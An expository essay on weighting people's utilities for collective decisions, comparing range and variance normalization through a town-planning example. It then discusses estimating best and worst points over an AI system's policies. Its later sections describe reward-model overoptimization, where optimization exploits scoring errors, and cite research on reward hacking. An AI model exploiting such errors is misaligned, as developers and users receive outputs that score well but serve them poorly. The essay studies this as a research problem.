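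Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to average the range of each theory's values across the menus the decision-maker might face, weighting each menu by its probability. Suppose the town always has its four original options, and in one case out of ten it could also choose a dump. Ana's expected range is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, and Ben's is 100. Leaving out constants, the library scores 7/19 + 0.5, or about 0.87, and the pool scores 1, so the pool wins every time, even when the dump is unavailable. If the dump is available in only one case out of a hundred, Ana's expected range is 10.9 and the library wins every time, by 1.14 to 1.

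Averaging makes the town consistent and reduces the influence of rare disasters, but it doesn't make the dump irrelevant. The result changes when the dump's probability passes about 4.4%, so the council would have to estimate how often a dump would be feasible. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would use the probabilities the decision-maker had before seeing any evidence as the weights. If the weights changed as she learned more, she might choose an option knowing she would later regret it. A group would have to agree on one set of these probabilities, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that any attempt to combine people's preferences under uncertainty needs this.

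A broad scale is also hard to use, since few people know how an option compares with everything they might ever have to choose from. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing which choice is correct, not offering a practical procedure. But MacAskill and Ord, who took that position with Cotton-Barratt, lean towards narrow scales in *Moral Uncertainty*, partly because people can apply them. The difficulty is serious for an arbitrator who has to decide, although rough estimates may be good enough. The town's council, for example, only needs to know whether the dump's probability is above or below 4.4%.

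### Leaving out dominated options

The nadir point depends only on Pareto-efficient outcomes, so the dump doesn't affect it. If we likewise discard dominated options (those that aren't Pareto-efficient) before measuring people's ranges, Ana's range returns to 10 and the library wins.

This remedy fails if the extreme option is somebody's favourite. If the waste company's offer makes the dump worth 101 to Ben, Ana's range is 100 again. The pool scores 1.89, the library 1.47 and the dump 1.00. The dump still loses, but including it makes the pool win instead of Ana's favourite, the library.

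The rule also lets a small change in how much one person likes an option change the result. Ben values the pool at 100. If the company's offer makes the dump worth 99 to him, the pool dominates the dump and the library wins, which gives Ana a utility of 7. If the offer makes the dump worth 101 to him, the pool wins and Ana's utility is 0.

Leaving out dominated options is still an improvement, because a disaster then counts only if somebody would gain from it. But in a large population, almost any option may benefit someone. Trimming the ends of each person's range instead would limit the effect of a single extreme option even when it has supporters.

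### A dollar as the common unit

We could take the unit from something outside the menu instead of looking for the right one. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested giving one dollar the same value under every theory. For people, this means measuring preferences by what each person would pay.

Suppose Ana would pay up to $1,000 to have the park instead of the pool, and Ben would pay up to $500 to have the pool instead of the park. If their utilities are proportional to money over these amounts, each of Ana's units is worth $100 and each of Ben's is worth $5. The park is then worth $1,000 in total, the library $950 and the pool $500. The dump is worth −$9,000, and adding it doesn't change the other totals. The method satisfies menu independence, but it violates Arrow's independence condition because it uses people's preferences about money as well as their preferences about the projects.

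One objection is that rich people will pay more. If Ben inherits a fortune and would now pay $5,000 for the pool instead of the park, the pool wins with $5,000 against $3,200 for the library, although he may not want to swim any more than before. People who don't care about money create a similar problem. A dollar means almost nothing to a monk, so his other wishes would be worth enormous sums and he would dominate the decision. The reader proposed replacing the dollar with a broad basket of resources, such as a small share of everything one owns. This would help with the monk if he cares about something in the basket, but probably not with the inheritance.

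Armstrong objected that the value of one more dollar describes a utility function at only one point, so two almost identical functions could get very different weights. The reader answered that most decisions involve small changes, for which local values are the relevant ones. This seems a fair answer for a decision about a bench, but less so for choices that would change someone's whole life.

The reader then found a worse problem. If utility grows with the logarithm of the money spent on someone's projects, an extra dollar is worth more to a person whose projects receive less. To make everyone's dollar count equally, the method has to reduce that person's weight. The reader had first assumed the opposite, and now feared that a party that lost some funding would lose weight, then more funding, until it had nothing.

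If everyone's utility is logarithmic, a short calculation suggests that Ana's share doesn't shrink to nothing. Suppose the town spends $10 of every $100 on Ana's projects and $90 on Ben's. An extra dollar is then worth 1/10 of a unit to Ana and 1/90 to Ben, so making it count equally for both gives them weights of 10 and 90. With those weights, the best division of $100 is again $10 for Ana and $90 for Ben. If the town had started with an even split, the method would have recommended keeping it. Because the method recommends whatever division already exists, the town can't use it to judge whether that division is fair. The reader still thought the idea sensible for value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want, but not for moral uncertainty.

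### Who writes the menu

When weights depend on the menu, someone who controls the menu can shift weight without lying about anyone's preferences. If Ben is the town clerk, he can add the car park, which is worth −5 to Ana. The car park is a sensible option to list, but adding it widens her range to 15 and gives him the pool. Ana can respond by adding an option that is worth −8 to Ben and no worse for her than the pool, which widens his range to 108 and narrowly restores the library. Ben can then look for something Ana dislikes more. The result may depend on who adds the last option before the list closes, or on who is better at thinking of options the other would hate.

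In the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the reader who proposed sampling policies instead of listing them all warned of this kind of manipulation, calling it "adversarial enumeration". With range normalization, the clerk can manipulate the result by adding just one extreme option. With methods that use an average, he can also do it by adding many similar options, none of them extreme.

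Peitler and Schlag make a related criticism of Yves Sprumont's version of relative utilitarianism, in which the planner specifies a set of relevant options and measures everyone's utility range over it. They argue that without further restrictions, a planner could justify almost any decision by handpicking this set. Their own axioms determine whether the relevant set is the menu or everything possible. This limits the planner's freedom, but somebody still has to judge whether a dump is feasible, or even possible.

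The council could ask for proof that each option can be carried out, but this wouldn't exclude the car park, which could be built. It could also close the list before asking residents for their utilities, but Ben could still propose the car park in time because he already knows that Ana dislikes car parks. Leaving out dominated options helps more. This would remove the car park, since it is worse for Ana than the park and no better for Ben. To get around that rule, Ben would have to find an option that Ana hates and somebody else really wants.

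## Variance normalization and its reference distribution

Adding one bad option can give Ben the pool because range normalization looks only at the two ends of Ana's scale. Variance normalization uses all the options and weights them by a reference distribution, which gives each option a probability. If μ is a person's mean utility under this distribution and σ is the standard deviation, an option *x* gets the score

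(*u(x)* − μ) / σ.

Each person's scores then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Statisticians call them standard scores or z-scores. We have to divide by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If we divided by the variance itself, doubling all of Ana's numbers would halve her scores, so her arbitrary unit wouldn't cancel. As before, we leave out anyone indifferent between all the options.

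Suppose the town's three projects are equally likely. Ana's mean is 5.67 and her standard deviation is 4.19, while Ben's are 50 and 40.8.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1.03 | −1.22 | −0.19 |
| Library | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Pool | −1.35 | 1.22 | −0.13 |

The library wins. Ana's weight is 9.7 times Ben's, close to the ten-to-one ratio under range normalization. The probabilities only set the units, and the town doesn't draw a project at random.

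### Equal say

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* contains the main defence of this method. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord judge a normalization by the principle of equal say, which holds that two equally probable moral theories should have equal influence on a person's decisions. To show what can go wrong, they take someone who is unsure whether to maximize average or total well-being but thinks the average view far more likely. If we choose units on which the two views agree about worlds with one inhabitant, the total view determines the answer to almost every practical question about population, because the real world has billions of inhabitants. If we instead choose units on which they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average view determines almost all the answers.

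The three philosophers disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories truly compare. They agree that it matters when the scale is meant to be fair, or to allow a decision when there is no true comparison.

They test several normalizations on four shapes of theory, and people's utilities could have the same shapes. The table gives a simple version of each, with 100 equally likely options on a scale from 0 to 1.

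| Shape | Values of the 100 options | Range | Maximum minus mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | 50 at 0, 50 at 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Outlier | 1 at 0, 98 at 0.5, 1 at 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Top-heavy | 1 at 0, 99 at 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Bottom-heavy | 99 at 0, 1 at 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Each normalization divides utilities by the number in its column, so a smaller number means a larger weight. The top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories are mirror images, and it is hard to see why either should get more weight. Mean-max normalization, the rule Armstrong found most appealing, gives the top-heavy theory 99 times the weight of the bottom-heavy one. Sen's scale, on which each person's utilities add up to 1, favors the bottom-heavy theory instead. Range and variance normalization both give the two equal weight.

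Range normalization does worse with the first two shapes. On the bipolar theory, half of all randomly drawn pairs of options differ by the full range, while on the outlier theory almost none do. So when the two ranges are set equal, the bipolar theory outweighs the outlier theory in nearly every ordinary conflict. Variance normalization compensates by giving the outlier theory about seven times the weight.

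Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate the problem with Sophie, who can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. She gives 99% credence to a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% to an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If the two theories' ranges are made equal, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as moving from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom. Saving a family of four is worth about one five-billionth of that distance, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

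This is a strong objection to range normalization, but variance normalization doesn't automatically avoid it. A scale with only two levels has a standard deviation of at most half its range, so on the absolutist theory lying is at least two standard deviations worse than telling the truth. With credences of 1% and 99%, Sophie may lie only if the utilitarian theory's standard deviation is below about 200 lives. An option that raises the chance of the worst outcome by one in a million is as bad as losing 10,000 lives. If one option in a thousand is like this, the standard deviation is above 300 lives, and Sophie must again tell the truth. The verdict depends on how much probability the reference distribution gives to high-stakes options.

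### Distance from indifference

Examples can't rule out every alternative to variance normalization, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments for it. In the first, they note that a theory that assigns every option the same value never affects a decision, and they propose measuring a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory.

For the three projects, we can plot Ana's utilities as the point (10, 7, 0) and Ben's as (0, 50, 100). Someone indifferent among the projects has a point with three equal coordinates. How far Ana's and Ben's points are from the nearest such point depends on how we measure distance.

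| Measure of distance | Ana's nearest indifferent value | Ana's distance | Ben's distance | Resulting normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Euclidean) distance | 5.67, her mean | 7.3 | 70.7 | Variance |
| Sum of the differences | 7, her median | 10 | 100 | Mean absolute deviation from the median |
| Largest single difference | 5, her midpoint | 5 | 50 | Range |

The Euclidean distance is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of options. That factor is the same for everyone, so equal distances mean equal variances. Measuring distance by the sum of the differences instead leads to a scale based on the options' average distance from the median. If distance is measured by the largest difference, it is half the range, so the same argument can also support equalizing ranges, the rule that failed in Sophie's case.

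The choice of metric therefore determines the result. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that Euclidean distance is the only one in this family that treats all directions in the space alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously right here. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015) proves that the round metric is the only Riemannian metric that respects the natural symmetries of the space of utility functions. This doesn't settle the choice, because a Riemannian metric resembles Euclidean distance at small scales by definition, so the theorem excludes the two alternatives in the table from the start.

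With the three projects, the choice of metric hardly matters. Ana's weight is 9.7 to 10 times Ben's on every metric, and the library wins. If we add the dump as a fourth option with the same weight as the others, the pool wins on every metric.

This points to a difficulty with the basic idea. Adding the dump moves Ana much further from indifference, so equal say requires shrinking her scale. But her strong feelings about the dump give her no extra influence over the choice between the library and the pool. More than 99% of the squared differences between her options now involve the dump, which nobody wants, so nearly all her say goes toward preventing something that wasn't going to happen.

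### Voting power

The second argument uses the idea of voting power, which is the chance that a person's vote decides an election when all combinations of other votes are equally likely. Suppose we add up everyone else's normalized utilities and then include Ana's with a tiny weight *p*. She can reverse the ranking of two options only if the gap between their totals was less than about *p* times the difference between her utilities for them. Because *p* is tiny, the chance of such a small gap is proportional to that difference. Ana's utilities for the park, library and pool are 10, 7 and 0, so she is 10/3 times as likely to reverse the ranking of the park and the pool as that of the park and the library.

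If we add up these chances over all pairs of options, Ana's voting power is proportional to the mean absolute difference between her utilities for two randomly drawn options. To give everyone equal power, we would have to equalize that quantity.

This calculation ignores how much Ana gains when she gets her way. Reversing the park and the pool is worth 10/3 times as much to her as reversing the park and the library, and it is also 10/3 times as likely. Her expected gain from each pair is therefore proportional to the square of the difference. The average squared difference between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance, so equal expected gains require equal variances. The proof measures these gains on the same normalized scale that determines the decision; otherwise we would need another common unit to compare Ana's gain with Ben's.

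Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the version with stakes because, by utilitarian standards, choosing the right option matters less when a pinprick is at stake than when a million deaths are. This is reasonable, but the version with stakes equalizes expected benefit. The version without stakes equalizes influence, which is closer to what people usually mean by an equal say in an election.

The same mathematics explains why variance normalization discourages lying when people don't know each other's utilities, a result Armstrong credits to Cotton-Barratt. Among all reports with the same variance, the honest one best matches a person's true utilities. Suppose Ana claims that the library is worth 10 to her instead of 7. Under the proof's assumptions, this raises her expected gain by about 8% with range normalization but lowers it by about 4% with variance normalization.

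The proof also assumes that options become available independently of one another and that small changes in weight have smooth effects. Most importantly, it assumes that we know nothing about everyone else's preferences, so every option is equally likely to be in the lead before we add Ana's utilities. The dump is then as likely to be leading as the library, which makes Ana's power to stop it valuable. In the actual town, the dump has no chance. If we used that knowledge, every pair that includes the dump would drop out, Ana's standard deviation would return to 4.19 and the library would win.

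If the reference distribution used the neighbours' actual preferences, Ana's weight would depend on them, and a new resident who loved dumps could reduce her weight. Assuming ignorance of those preferences avoids this and keeps the scale neutral between people with popular and unpopular tastes, but it also makes voting power a poor guide to Ana's actual influence.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that variance normalization is the best statistical method, because it follows from what they consider the most natural version of each argument, and no other rule has support from both. This is some evidence for variance over its rivals. But both arguments treat the options symmetrically, so their agreement doesn't help us decide how much weight the dump should get.

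### How probable is the dump?

Suppose the dump has some probability in the reference distribution and the three projects share the rest equally. The library beats the pool if Ana's weight is more than 50/7 (about 7.1) times Ben's.

| Probability of X (toxic dump) | Ana's standard deviation | Ben's standard deviation | Ana's weight relative to Ben's | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 40.8 | 9.7 | Library |
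| 0.1% | 5.2 | 40.8 | 7.9 | Library |
| 1% | 10.4 | 40.9 | 3.9 | Pool |
| 25% | 41.6 | 41.5 | 1.0 | Pool |

The winner changes at a probability of about 0.17%. When all four options are equally likely, Ana's and Ben's weights are almost equal, so the result is nearly the same as adding the original numbers.

Variance normalization improves on range normalization in one respect. A sufficiently improbable option has almost no effect, whereas under range normalization the dump has its full effect as soon as it is on the list, however improbable it is. But because variance squares the distances, the probability may have to be extremely low. If the dump were worth −9,000 to Ana instead of −90, it would change the result at a probability of about one in five million. The other two measures of spread don't square anything and are less sensitive. The original dump changes the result at a probability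 of about 1% with the mean absolute difference and 1.5% with the mean absolute deviation from the median.

The theorem about voting power weights each pair of options in proportion to the product of their chances of being available. If the three projects are on every menu, the dump reaches 0.17% of the distribution when it is on about one menu in 200. If the empty site is always available too, the threshold is 0.9% of menus. When we averaged ranges over menus with the same options, the threshold was 4.4% of menus.

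So the method needs an accurate probability for an option the town would never choose. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues again use the decision-maker's probabilities from before any evidence, which they call her fundamental prior, so that the scale doesn't change as she learns.

Bayesians disagree about what determines a person's prior. Subjective Bayesians think that reason alone doesn't dictate where beliefs should start, so they treat Ana's prior as a psychological fact about her. Objective Bayesians think that rational principles limit it or determine it completely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't take sides, since they need only some prior to define the variance.

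Its existence doesn't tell the council what it is. The town may have records showing that nobody has proposed a dump for a century, but a prior must ignore them. It is doubtful that anyone has beliefs from before all evidence that are precise enough to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises the more general problem that there are infinitely many possible options, and no principled way of weighting them is obvious. (Even with a prior, the variance can be infinite for some unbounded utilities.)

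A group also has to share one prior. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that combining preferences under uncertainty requires shared probabilities anyway. Their answer rests on Broome's result that when people disagree about probabilities, a group's preferences can't both be coherent and respect unanimity.

The answer is correct about the formal requirement, but the two uses of probability differ in practice. If Ana and Ben disagree about whether the library roof will leak, a surveyor can help settle it, but no evidence can settle a disagreement about what to believe before seeing any evidence. Ben also gains directly from a distribution that makes the dump more probable.

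### Duplicates and indistinguishable worlds

The simplest reference distribution makes all options equally likely, but then the result depends on how we count them. Ana could make the library win again by listing about 200 copies of each project, which would lower the dump's probability to below 0.17%.

In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, one theory assigns four options the values 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another assigns them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both variances are 54. If we split the last option into two versions that are equally good on both theories, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence although nothing of moral importance has changed.

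MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that we should compare options by size instead of counting them. They picture the possibilities as a region with a total area of 1, with each option occupying part of it. If the last option has an area of 1/4, its two versions might have 1/8 each, and both variances remain 54. This solves the problem of duplicates, including Ana's 200 copies, as long as we know each option's size before we split it. The size of the dump relative to the library remains open.

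Armstrong tested range, mean-max, min-mean, variance and mean-difference normalization in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes his work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. He took the options to be all the deterministic policies an agent could follow. In his first test, he added a policy with the same expected utilities as an existing one, and only range normalization was unaffected.

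Armstrong's second test concerns worlds that differ only in some way nobody cares about. The agent learns which world it is in before it acts, so a policy can prescribe different actions in two such worlds. Armstrong thinks a good normalization should give the same result whether we treat them as two worlds or one. Range, mean-max and min-mean normalization pass this test, but variance and mean-difference normalization fail it.

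Suppose an AI system will face one of two questions, each with probability one half. The first matters only to Ana and the second only to Ben. Each question has two possible answers, worth 1 and 0 to the person concerned. If all policies are equally likely, Ana's and Ben's expected utilities both have a standard deviation of 0.25.

Suppose Ben's question could be written in black or blue ink, with equal probability. Some policies now answer it well in one colour and badly in the other, and their expected utilities lie in the middle of Ben's range. His standard deviation drops to about 0.18, which increases his weight by 41%. With a hundred equally likely shades of ink, his weight would increase tenfold. The added weight could decide a third question on which he and Ana disagree. His range stays the same, because the best policy still answers well in every colour and the worst answers badly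 in every colour.

Armstrong considered this a serious problem, since the world is full of such details and we can't ignore them when using the method. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have a good reply. They would measure the variance within each decision and average over decisions, instead of measuring it over complete policies. Two versions of Ben's question, each half as likely as the original, would then contribute exactly as much as the original does.

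But this requires a principled way to count decisions. If the system settles Ben's question in two steps, each worth half as much, each step has a quarter of the variance. His average variance is then half of Ana's, and his weight again rises by 41%.

Another possible reply, which Armstrong mentions, is to keep complete policies but give simpler ones more probability. Policies that ignore the ink are simpler, so the details would have less effect, though they would still have some. The result would then also depend on the language we use to measure simplicity.

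### Choosing a distribution for many users

When one AI system serves many people, someone has to choose a single reference distribution for all of them. By default, the developer would choose it, although users could vote on it or a regulator could set it. Whoever chooses it can influence how much weight each person's preferences get, just as a town clerk can by choosing which options go on the menu.

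A developer might use the system's past requests as the reference distribution, since they are at least observable. Suppose one user has a stake in every request, while another has an equally large stake but only in medical requests, which make up 1% of the total. If each stake is equally likely to be a gain or a loss of one unit, the standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, so the second user gets ten times the weight on medical questions. This fits the principle of equal say, because she gives up all influence on other subjects. But the weights change whenever the mix of requests does, and a fundamental prior was supposed to prevent that instability. Users could also manipulate the weights. For example, Ben could flood the system with questions about dumps to increase Ana's variance and lower her weight.

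The developer could also sample from the policies the system might follow. A reader of Armstrong's post thought variance especially suitable for this, because it can be estimated from a random sample without a complete list of policies. Rare extremes make such estimates unreliable. If the dump has a probability of 0.17%, a sample of 600 options will miss it about 37% of the time. Whether the town gets the library or the pool may depend on whether the sample includes the dump.

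The same reader suggested picking a person at random and following their favourite policy, a method Armstrong later used in his random-dictator policy. The resulting distribution doesn't depend on the developer's judgment about which options are likely. In the town example, it gives standard deviations of 5 for Ana and 50 for Ben, so the library wins with or without the dump.

Using the draw to measure variance avoids the double advantage for large groups, at least in the simplest cases. If Cleo shares Ana's tastes, the park has a probability of 2/3 and the pool 1/3, but Ana's standard deviation is still a tenth of Ben's. However, Dev, the café owner, would have a standard deviation of zero, just as he had a denominator of zero in Armstrong's formula. We would also still have to find each user's best policy for an AI system.

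## Estimating the best and worst points over an AI's policies

Relative utilitarianism, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Armstrong's random-dictator rule need each person's highest attainable utility, and relative utilitarianism also needs the lowest. When the options are four uses of a vacant site, we can read these numbers from a table. An AI system has too many policies to list in a table, but in one kind of problem we can still calculate them exactly.

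### Small problems with exact answers

Suppose an AI system schedules events in the hall of the town's new library. When the hall is in good condition, the system can choose a quiet day, worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, or a party, worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben. A party leaves the hall worn, and the system must spend the next day on repairs, which are worth 0 to both.

This is a small Markov decision process. Such a process has a set of states (here "good" and "worn"), a set of actions, and a probability of moving from one state to another after each action. Each person also has a reward function, which gives each action's value to her in each state.

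If we judge a schedule by its long-run average daily reward, we only need to know how often the system takes each action in each state. These frequencies are the policy's state-action occupancy measure. For the hall, they are the shares of quiet days, parties and repairs. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1. The hall must also become worn as often as it gets repaired, so the shares of parties and repairs are equal. In general, a policy must enter and leave each state equally often.

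Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, use these frequencies to combine the preferences of people with different reward functions. If *d(s, a)* is the frequency of action *a* in state *s*, person *i*'s average reward is

*Jᵢ* = the sum over all *s* and *a* of *d(s, a)* × *Rᵢ(s, a)*.

Both this sum and the conditions on the frequencies are linear, so finding a person's best policy is a linear program, which fast algorithms can solve. Minimizing the same sum gives her worst policy. Two linear programs per person therefore set everyone's range, and Alamdari and colleagues rescale each person's rewards this way. The method also works if earlier rewards count for more than later ones, because the conditions stay linear.

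In the hall, Ana's average reward can be anything from 0 to 1, but Ben's can only reach 0.5 because every party is followed by a day of repairs. If we measured the ranges over single days, both would be 1, and maximizing the sum of the rewards would make every day a quiet day for Ana. Over policies, Ben's range is half of Ana's, so relative utilitarianism doubles his weight and all schedules tie. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a cycle of two quiet days, a party and a repair day, which gives each of them half of their maximum.

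Linear programming saves a lot of computation even in small problems. In the earlier example, the agent has twenty situations and more than a million policies, but the linear program has only 40 variables.

### What a search can miss

The linear program requires a list of states, the probabilities of moving between them and everyone's rewards. For a chatbot, the state includes the whole conversation. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different 100-fragment replies. The developer can't list them all, so it has to try some policies and keep the best it finds.

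If the developer can measure a person's utilities exactly, the best policy it finds gives a lower bound on the person's true maximum, and the worst policy it finds gives an upper bound on the true minimum. The search can therefore underestimate the person's range but never overestimate it.

Suppose one policy in a million gives a person a utility of 1 and all the others give her between 0 and 0.5. A thousand random samples have a 0.1% chance of including the best policy. If they miss it, her estimated range is half its true width, which doubles her weight in a sum. The developer would need about 700,000 samples for an even chance of finding the policy, and three million for a 95% chance. A thousand samples are plenty to estimate her average utility, but the maximum can depend on a single policy. Training a system to serve her will usually find much better policies than random sampling, though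 the developer still won't know how much better the best one is.

Searching more policies for one person than for another also distorts the comparison. Suppose Ana's and Cleo's utilities have the same normal distribution over policies, but the developer samples 10,000 policies for Ana and 100 for Cleo. On average, Ana's best sample is about 3.9 standard deviations above her mean and Cleo's is about 2.5 above hers, and their worst samples are equally far below. Ana's range therefore looks about 54% wider, so when their utilities are rescaled by range and added, hers gets only 65% of the weight of Cleo's, purely because of the unequal search. A developer could easily create such a gap by searching longest for the people who use the system most or give the most feedback.

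### The optimizer's curse

A developer usually can't measure utilities exactly, so it relies on a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score an AI system's outputs. Errors in these scores push the estimate of the maximum upwards, even if they average out to zero, because picking the highest score favours policies with positive errors. Suppose 100 policies are equally good for Ana, and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 too high on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

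Now suppose the policies' true utilities also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. Measured from the mean, the best of the 100 policies is worth 2.5 on average. The highest score is about 3.5, but the policy that gets it is worth only 1.8. So the developer overstates Ana's maximum and also picks a policy that falls short of it.

In this example, a wider search still finds better policies, though they improve less than their scores do. With other kinds of error, a wider search finds worse policies. Suppose Ana's true maximum is 10, but the reward model mistakenly gives a score of 20 to one reply in 10,000, and these replies are worth nothing to her. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 replies, it will choose a worthless one about 1% of the time. With 100,000 replies, it will almost certainly choose one. Ana's true utility then falls to 0, while the estimate of her maximum rises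 to 20.

AI researchers call this overoptimization. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its judgments. As they optimized a system for a smaller model's scores, its score from the large model, which they treated as the true reward, first rose and then stalled or fell. They measured how far the system had moved from its starting policy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same outputs.

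Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how this depends on the amount of data. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The system learns which response is better in each of *M* pairs and may move at most a divergence *K* from its starting policy. Its true reward can then rise by at most

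σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *p* is the fraction of responses that are relevant to any one prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the bound, but it gives the system more room to exploit errors.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to make up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these comparisons and used each one to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true reward grew roughly in line with the square root of log *M*, which rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log *M* fits about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The "true" reward is itself a model's score,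 so the experiments don't test how well the formula describes human preferences.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimization also affects systems trained on human comparisons without a separate reward model, and systems that generate several outputs and pick the best. A developer that uses any of these methods to estimate people's maxima should therefore expect overoptimization.

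Errors can also differ from person to person. If the errors in Ana's scores are as large as the true differences between her options, and Ben's scores have no errors, her range will look about 41% too wide. A group that supplied few judgments may have larger errors, and so seem to have more at stake than it does. But some reward models keep their scores close to the average when they have little data, which makes the group's range look too narrow. The developer has to know which kind of error it faces to correct for it.

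### Who gains from a wrong ideal point

Overstating a person's maximum can hurt or help them, depending on the rule. The table shows what happens in the town if the arbitrator knows everything except Ana's maximum, which is really 10. Both residents' lower anchors are 0.

| Estimate of Ana's maximum | Relative utilitarianism picks | Ana gets | Ana expects under Kalai–Smorodinsky | Ben expects under Kalai–Smorodinsky |
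|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Park | 10 | 3.7 | 73.7 |
| 7 | Library | 7 | 4.7 | 66.7 |
| 10 (correct) | Library | 7 | 5.8 | 58.3 |
| 20 | Pool | 0 | 7.7 | 38.5 |

If the arbitrator puts Ana's maximum at 20, relative utilitarianism halves her weight. The library scores 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85 and the pool scores 1, so Ana gets the pool, her worst project. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the same mistake helps her, because every project seems to take her only half as far towards her maximum. The solution becomes a lottery with a 77% chance of the library and a 23% chance of the park.

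This means that neither overestimating nor underestimating is safe under both rules. A developer that deliberately estimates Ana's maximum on the high side protects her under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule but harms her under relative utilitarianism. Ana would therefore like a Kalai–Smorodinsky arbitrator to believe that some undiscovered policy would benefit her greatly, and a relative utilitarian to believe that no policy would benefit her much.

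As the dump showed, errors in the lower anchor work in the same direction under both rules, so a search that misses some policies that are terrible for Ana favours her under both.

The rules also respond differently to small errors. Relative utilitarianism picks the library for any estimate of Ana's maximum between 6 and 14, so an error of 30% does no harm. Outside that range, it picks a different project. The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery changes gradually with the estimate, so small errors do a little harm and large ones don't cause a sudden switch.

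If the arbitrator overstates both residents' ranges by the same factor, neither rule's choice changes. So the size of the errors matters less than how much they differ between people.

Experiments that test a rule with a fixed ideal point can't detect these effects. In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent steers a submarine in search of treasure and sometimes overestimates what it will achieve. One of the rules tested measures distance from an ideal point, but the experimenters set that point at the true maxima plus a small margin, so errors in the anchor don't affect the results.

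### Payoff tables and the nadir point

To estimate the worst feasible outcome for Ana by searching over policies, a developer would have to optimize the system to harm her, at least in simulation. Estimating the nadir point, which lists each person's lowest utility among Pareto-efficient outcomes, doesn't require this.

A common shortcut is to build a payoff table, which lists everybody's utility under each person's best policy, and take the lowest number in each person's column. In the town, Ana's favourite policy gives the residents utilities of (10, 0) and Ben's gives them (0, 100), so the column minimums give the nadir point, (0, 0).

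With two people, the shortcut is exact if we choose efficient policies. Among efficient outcomes, Ana can gain only if Ben loses, so her utility is lowest where Ben's is highest. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) contains a proof.

This method can go wrong when several policies are tied as best for one person. Suppose the system can build the pool and also leave the rubble outside Ana's house, and Ben doesn't care about the rubble. A search that maximizes only Ben's utility may return this policy, and the lowest utility we record for Ana is then below her nadir value. We can avoid this mistake by choosing the policy Ana likes most among those that are best for Ben. If the search finds only approximately best policies, we can't do this exactly, but we can maximize Ben's utility plus a small positive multiple of Ana's.

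With three people, the shortcut can fail even without ties. Suppose Ana, Ben and Dev must agree on a summer programme for the library.

| Programme | Ana | Ben | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading nights | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disco nights | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Food market | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Street party | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The payoff table contains only the first three rows, because the street party is nobody's favourite. Its lowest number for Ana is 0.5. But the street party is efficient, since no other programme or lottery gives both Ben and Dev 0.9, so her true nadir value is 0. Using 0.5 instead halves her range and so doubles her weight. With the correct nadir point, the street party has the highest total of range-normalized scores at 1.6, ahead of 1.5 for the disco and the market and 1.0 for the reading nights. With the payoff table's numbers, the other three programmes tie at 1.0 and the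 street party comes last with 0.6. The error arises because Ana's worst efficient outcome is a compromise between Ben and Dev, so it can't occur with only two people.

In *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming*, van Rossum and Dollevoet (2025) describe an assignment problem in which ties make it harder to estimate the nadir point from a payoff table. The efficient assignments give three people payoffs of (0, 2, 4), (1, 1, 4) or (2, 2, 2), so the nadir point is (0, 1, 2). The second and third people each have two best assignments, so there are four possible payoff tables, and only one of them gives the correct nadir point.

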